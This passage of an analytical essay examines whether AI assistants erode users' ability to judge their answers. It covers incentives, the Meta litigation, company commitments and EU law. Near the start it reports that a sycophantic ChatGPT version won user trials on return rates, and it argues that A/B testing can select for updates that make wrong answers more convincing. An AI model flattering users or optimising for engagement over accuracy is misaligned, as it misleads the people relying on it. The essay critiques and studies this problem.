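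The Decoder, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success, and that the version OpenAI favoured had won its trial because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. OpenAI's account doesn't mention return rates, but it lists "usage patterns" among what such trials measure, so the two accounts are compatible.

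A sycophantic assistant could make its users' calibration worse while its ratings rise. Suppose the bookkeeper is right about 60% of a set of payroll questions and 70% confident in each answer. She tells the assistant her answers, and it agrees every time. Her confidence rises to 90% but her accuracy stays at 60%, so her Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.33. She may well give the conversation a thumbs-up because it was pleasant, much as the Claude users described earlier favoured conversations that could have distorted their beliefs. A test based on RAIR and RSR would not detect the problem, because both scores use only cases where the assistant disagrees with her.

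OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better target than a thumbs-up on one answer. But it would reveal this kind of harm only if the bookkeeper eventually found out she had been wrong.

A company could release updates that make its users worse calibrated without anyone there intending it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares the approval of updates to reinforcement learning, in which a model changes only in ways that raise its reward. A company that releases only the updates that bring users back is selecting for return visits, whatever the updates were meant to do. Suppose a team tries 100 changes, and ten of them please users by making wrong answers more convincing. If nine of those ten raise return visits, along with 41 of the other 90, the team will keep 50 changes, and the harmful share will rise from 10%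 to 18%.

The analogy is limited because a training run makes many small updates, while a company approves a few large ones and can reject one despite good metrics, as OpenAI's testers wanted it to do.

### What each kind of income rewards

A company may also worry that teaching users to check answers would reduce its income. The effect depends on how the company charges. Suppose the bookkeeper asks 100 questions a month and the company earns $20 a month from her, either through a subscription or at 20 cents a question from advertisers or usage fees. If she has a 5% chance of leaving each month, she stays for 20 months on average and brings in $400.

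The company then adds a display that shows how confident the assistant is. She learns that it is weak on payroll tax and takes those questions elsewhere, so she now asks it 80 questions a month. The table shows her total value to the company in three cases.

| Monthly chance of leaving, after the change | Subscription | Advertising or usage fees |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 6% | $333 | $267 |
| Stays at 5% | $400 | $320 |
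| Falls to 4% | $500 | $400 |

A subscription company gains if better judgement makes the user even slightly more likely to stay, and it saves the cost of answering the 20 questions a month she no longer asks. A company that earns money on each question needs her chance of leaving to fall by a fifth to break even, ignoring running costs. These figures are invented, and no published experiment seems to have measured how such a display affects use over months. She might instead use the assistant more once she knew where it was reliable.

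Advertising creates a further problem, because users who readily accept recommendations are worth more to advertisers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that the advertisements would not influence answers and said that it does not optimise for time spent in the product. A few weeks later, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of advertisements, partly because advertising would give the company a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return.

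A lab that sells subscriptions still has that reason, since people who stop coming back eventually cancel. OpenAI was using the return rates that The Decoder describes to guide decisions well before ChatGPT had advertisements.

Software developers and businesses pay most usage fees, and they can compare their bills with the results, which gives them some protection against an assistant that wastes their money. But the company earns more from longer answers and repeated attempts, and it can also sell a service in which a second model checks the first one's work. That service might catch many errors without improving the user's own judgement.

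### Internal research in court

Company lawyers may also object to the study because its findings could be used against the company in court. In 2026, American states used Meta's internal research as evidence against it in a case about harm to children on Facebook and Instagram.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. According to Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026), a lawyer for California told jurors they would see a Meta study titled "The young ones are the best ones". The first witness was Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who later returned as a contractor to work on safety. He said that engineers had good ideas for showing users less content about eating disorders, but that internal reviews weakened the ideas until they made no difference. According to OPB's *California says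 states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), he also testified that internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta acknowledged in public.

Meta's lawyer replied that the company had worked to make its apps safer and to share information with the public, and that the states mostly objected to how it had done so.

The jury never had to decide, because in the trial's second week Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several other jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States. The privacy group EPIC says the states' claims relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The agreement still needed a court's approval, and it did not end the thousands of similar cases brought by individuals and school districts.

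Meta had already lost two related cases that year. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to one young woman and awarded her $6 million, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Meta appealed in July. In August, a New Mexico case ended in a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta.

One of the studies disclosed through discovery closely resembles the paid-abstention trials described earlier. In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to court filings described by Carrier Management (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the result.

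Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Mercury was a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that it failed. Legal Reader quotes him explaining that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better just because they have given it up.

That objection is fair for a study that asks people how they feel, but it would be harder to make against a calibration study, which would rely mainly on tests marked by experts. The stronger evidence would be more useful to the company, but also to anyone suing it.

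The states did not object to Meta's research itself. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, they alleged that Meta designed features to exploit teenagers' vulnerabilities and keep them engaged, and that it publicly played down harms its own research had documented. A lab that published its findings promptly would be much less open to a charge of concealment. It would also have to be willing to change its product, because publishing would not protect it from a complaint about the product's design, or from one like Béjar's, that the company knew about a problem and did too little about it. A lab's lawyers could still conclude from these cases that it is safest not to run a study, but a lab without one could be accused of failing to investigate.

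The comparison with Meta is also imperfect. The states alleged that Meta had harmed children's mental health. A finding that accountants catch fewer of an assistant's errors than they used to would be much less likely to sway a jury. The risk is greater for products that advise teenagers or people in distress about their lives.

### Who would gain from the results?

Business customers have the clearest financial reason to want such a study, since they pay for the errors their staff accept. Suppose a firm has 20 bookkeepers who each ask 100 questions a month, and 5% of the answers are wrong. If the bookkeepers accept 77% of the wrong answers, as in the earlier example of month 6, 77 errors a month get into the firm's work, compared with 50 if they accepted 50%. If each error costs £100 to fix, the firm would save £2,700 a month at the lower rate, far more than the £400 it would pay for 20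 subscriptions at £20. The saving would be smaller if the bookkeepers also became warier of correct answers. The firm also has more at stake than its staff do, as in Huang and colleagues' model.

The firm's interest will influence a vendor only if the firm can compare products. A vendor that publishes a figure of 50% may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a seller might not benefit from withholding information about its product. Suppose three vendors have users who accept 30%, 50% and 70% of wrong answers, and buyers know these figures but not which vendor each belongs to. If no vendor publishes, buyers will assume about 50% for each, so the best vendor gains by publishing. Buyers will then assume about 60% for the other two, so the middle vendor gains by publishing too, and buyers can work out the last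 vendor's figure.

The argument assumes that every vendor has a figure and that buyers know this. But a vendor may be silent because it has never run the study, and buyers can't distinguish that from hiding a bad result. They also can't easily verify a published figure. Buyers would have to make it normal for vendors to run the study before silence could count against one.

The closest labs have come to running such a study is in schools. Education ministries and parents want to know whether students learn anything, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to develop its measurement suite and test it in Estonia.

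Companies also lose trust when something goes wrong in public. At the time of the rollback, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI had to explain to them why it had ignored its own testers. A few confident mistakes can damage an individual user's trust for a long time, as happened in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues. A company that knew where its users were too trusting could warn them before they learned it from a mistake.

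Labs have sometimes published results that made them look bad. Anthropic released the coding trial in which developers with AI learned less, and the study that found Claude conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, which Mitchell and colleagues cite as an example of a controlled long-term study. Fang and colleagues reported in 2025 that participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally, and socialised less with other people. The trial did not randomise the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more.

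That trial is good evidence that a lab can randomise about a thousand people, follow them for weeks and publish an awkward result. It is weaker evidence that a lab would do the same for calibration. The trial lasted one month rather than six, and loneliness has many causes besides a chatbot, whereas a company would find it harder to blame something else if users accepted more and more of its assistant's errors. Anthropic's coding trial used an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it did not directly test Claude.

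Published studies also can't show how many others a company ran and kept to itself. Outsiders learned about Mercury only because a court made Meta hand over the documents.

### What have the companies promised?

Both companies discourage unhealthy reliance in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic, and since October 2025 it has also told them not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

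Anthropic's constitution for Claude goes further towards calibration. Besides the test of whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on an AI, it compares that reliance with relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. It describes such trust as healthy if the source is reliable and the trust depends on that reliability. Anthropic wants Claude to help bring about a world in which people's trust in AI responds to whether AI deserves it. This is very close to calibration about the assistant, including Lee and See's temporal specificity.

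Neither document contains a number, and the constitution does not specify how well Claude's users should be able to judge its answers or what Anthropic would do if they got worse at it.

OpenAI has made firmer commitments about releases. After the rollback, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials looked good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It announced this in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

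These tests score the model's replies. In difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated graders rated an updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. A model could pass such a test while its users grew more dependent on it over six months, because one good reply is weak evidence of the effect of thousands. The test also covers only emotional reliance. Neither company appears to have made a release depend on how many errors users catch or how well they work without the assistant.

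A company could adopt such a rule without waiting six months for each release. It could give a consenting panel the new model for two weeks, plant errors in some of the answers, and delay the release if the panel accepted substantially more wrong answers without accepting more right ones. A short test would miss slow changes in habits, but it would catch an update that made errors more convincing.

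### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them automatically. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

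Article 14 would probably not cover the bookkeeper's assistant on either timetable, because drafting letters and answering tax questions are not on the list of high-risk uses. It might cover a tutor that assesses what students have learned, but the provider could try to comply with training materials and an on-screen warning. The article requires the provider to make awareness possible, and the Tartu experiment described earlier gives reason to doubt that awareness alone helps people spot errors.

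Article 14 could be read more strictly in combination with Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how the systems perform in use and to check that they still comply. A regulator could argue that a provider can't know whether its system supports proper oversight unless it measures how often the overseers catch mistakes, which would oblige the provider to run part of the study. The text doesn't explicitly require this, and providers would probably resist it.

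Laws on companion chatbots deal with a different kind of reliance. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York has required similar reminders since November 2025.

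These laws don't cover most workplace assistants, and a reminder that the assistant is an AI doesn't help users identify its wrong answers. But the reports required in California set a useful precedent, because operators will have to collect a statistic about their users and send it to a public body.

### Who should choose the yardstick?

A company that ran the study itself would decide which tasks to include, which answers counted as wrong and which results to announce, and readers would have little way of checking. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, an August 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, Eileen Guo quotes Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel on the usage reports that AI companies publish: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports did not mention erotic or pornographic content, although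 people certainly use chatbots for it.

Reuel and her colleagues have built a public alternative, the AI Observatory, from seven sets of conversations that people agreed to share. It contains 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users and 52 models. It is useful for checking what people ask about, but it would be little use for measuring calibration over time, because it averages only about five conversations per user and doesn't record which answers were right.

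Preregistration, in which researchers publish their measures and analysis plan before collecting data, would limit a company's freedom to choose which results to report. Suppose an assistant has no effect on its users, and the company tests five independent measures in each of three months. At the usual significance level, each of the 15 tests has a 2.5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.975¹⁵, or about 32%, and an unregistered study could present that one as its main finding. Some journals agree to publish a study based on its plan, whatever the results, which would also make it harder for a company to withhold unfavorable ones.

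Preregistration doesn't prevent a company from choosing an easy test. Outside researchers could design the test instead, as they did in Anthropic's pilot. Anthropic had little say over the findings. It asked for corrections only to descriptions of its method, and it has released the data the researchers received.

Anthropic still decided who took part, choosing groups it already knew and trusted, and its own team had the final say on what data to share. By Anthropic's account, staff altered or removed groups of results covering 3–4% of conversations in each study, mostly because the results described ways around Claude's safeguards. The company gave its reasons each time, and there is no sign that it hid anything embarrassing. But the arrangement depends on the company's goodwill, and some outside evaluators have had less generous terms. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside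 evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets.

A calibration study would reveal less about how a model works than an evaluation of its training would. But it would reveal how often the assistant is wrong on each kind of task, which a company might not want its competitors to know.

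Researchers could also agree on shared measures, so that no company chose its own. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Google, Cornell and Stanford, call for common ways to measure how people change as they use chatbots, and for shared records of long-term use. They would study the model as an intervention on people, like a drug in a trial. They also want developers to use these measures in training, so that models serve users' long-term interests instead of short-term engagement. Training on the measures could make them less reliable, since a model trained to raise a score may learn to raise it without helping anyone. Independent testers would need questions that no developer had trained on.

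Large buyers may be best able to run such a study. A health service or an accounting firm can see the letters its staff send, the corrections they make and the complaints that come in, so it has much of the ground truth that a lab lacks. It could introduce an assistant in randomly chosen offices first, then test staff both there and in the offices still waiting. Its contract could also require the vendor, for example, to supply usage records, keep old answers for later tests and give notice of model updates. A firm of 20 bookkeepers has little power to insist on such terms, but it could use the results if a larger buyer published them.

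Courts and regulators can impose stronger arrangements than a buyer can. Under Meta's settlement, an independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, systems and raw data, according to Tech Policy Press. Jurist's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries of the findings. Meta will also help set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

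A similar foundation for AI assistants could recruit one panel of users who agree to let researchers link their records over time, give them the same tests whichever product they use, and publish every result. Their consent would avoid much of the privacy problem that Anthropic has yet to solve for long-term studies. The foundation would still depend on the labs for records of which model each person used and when that model changed. Meta agreed to its foundation only after years of litigation, and no AI company has yet offered one.
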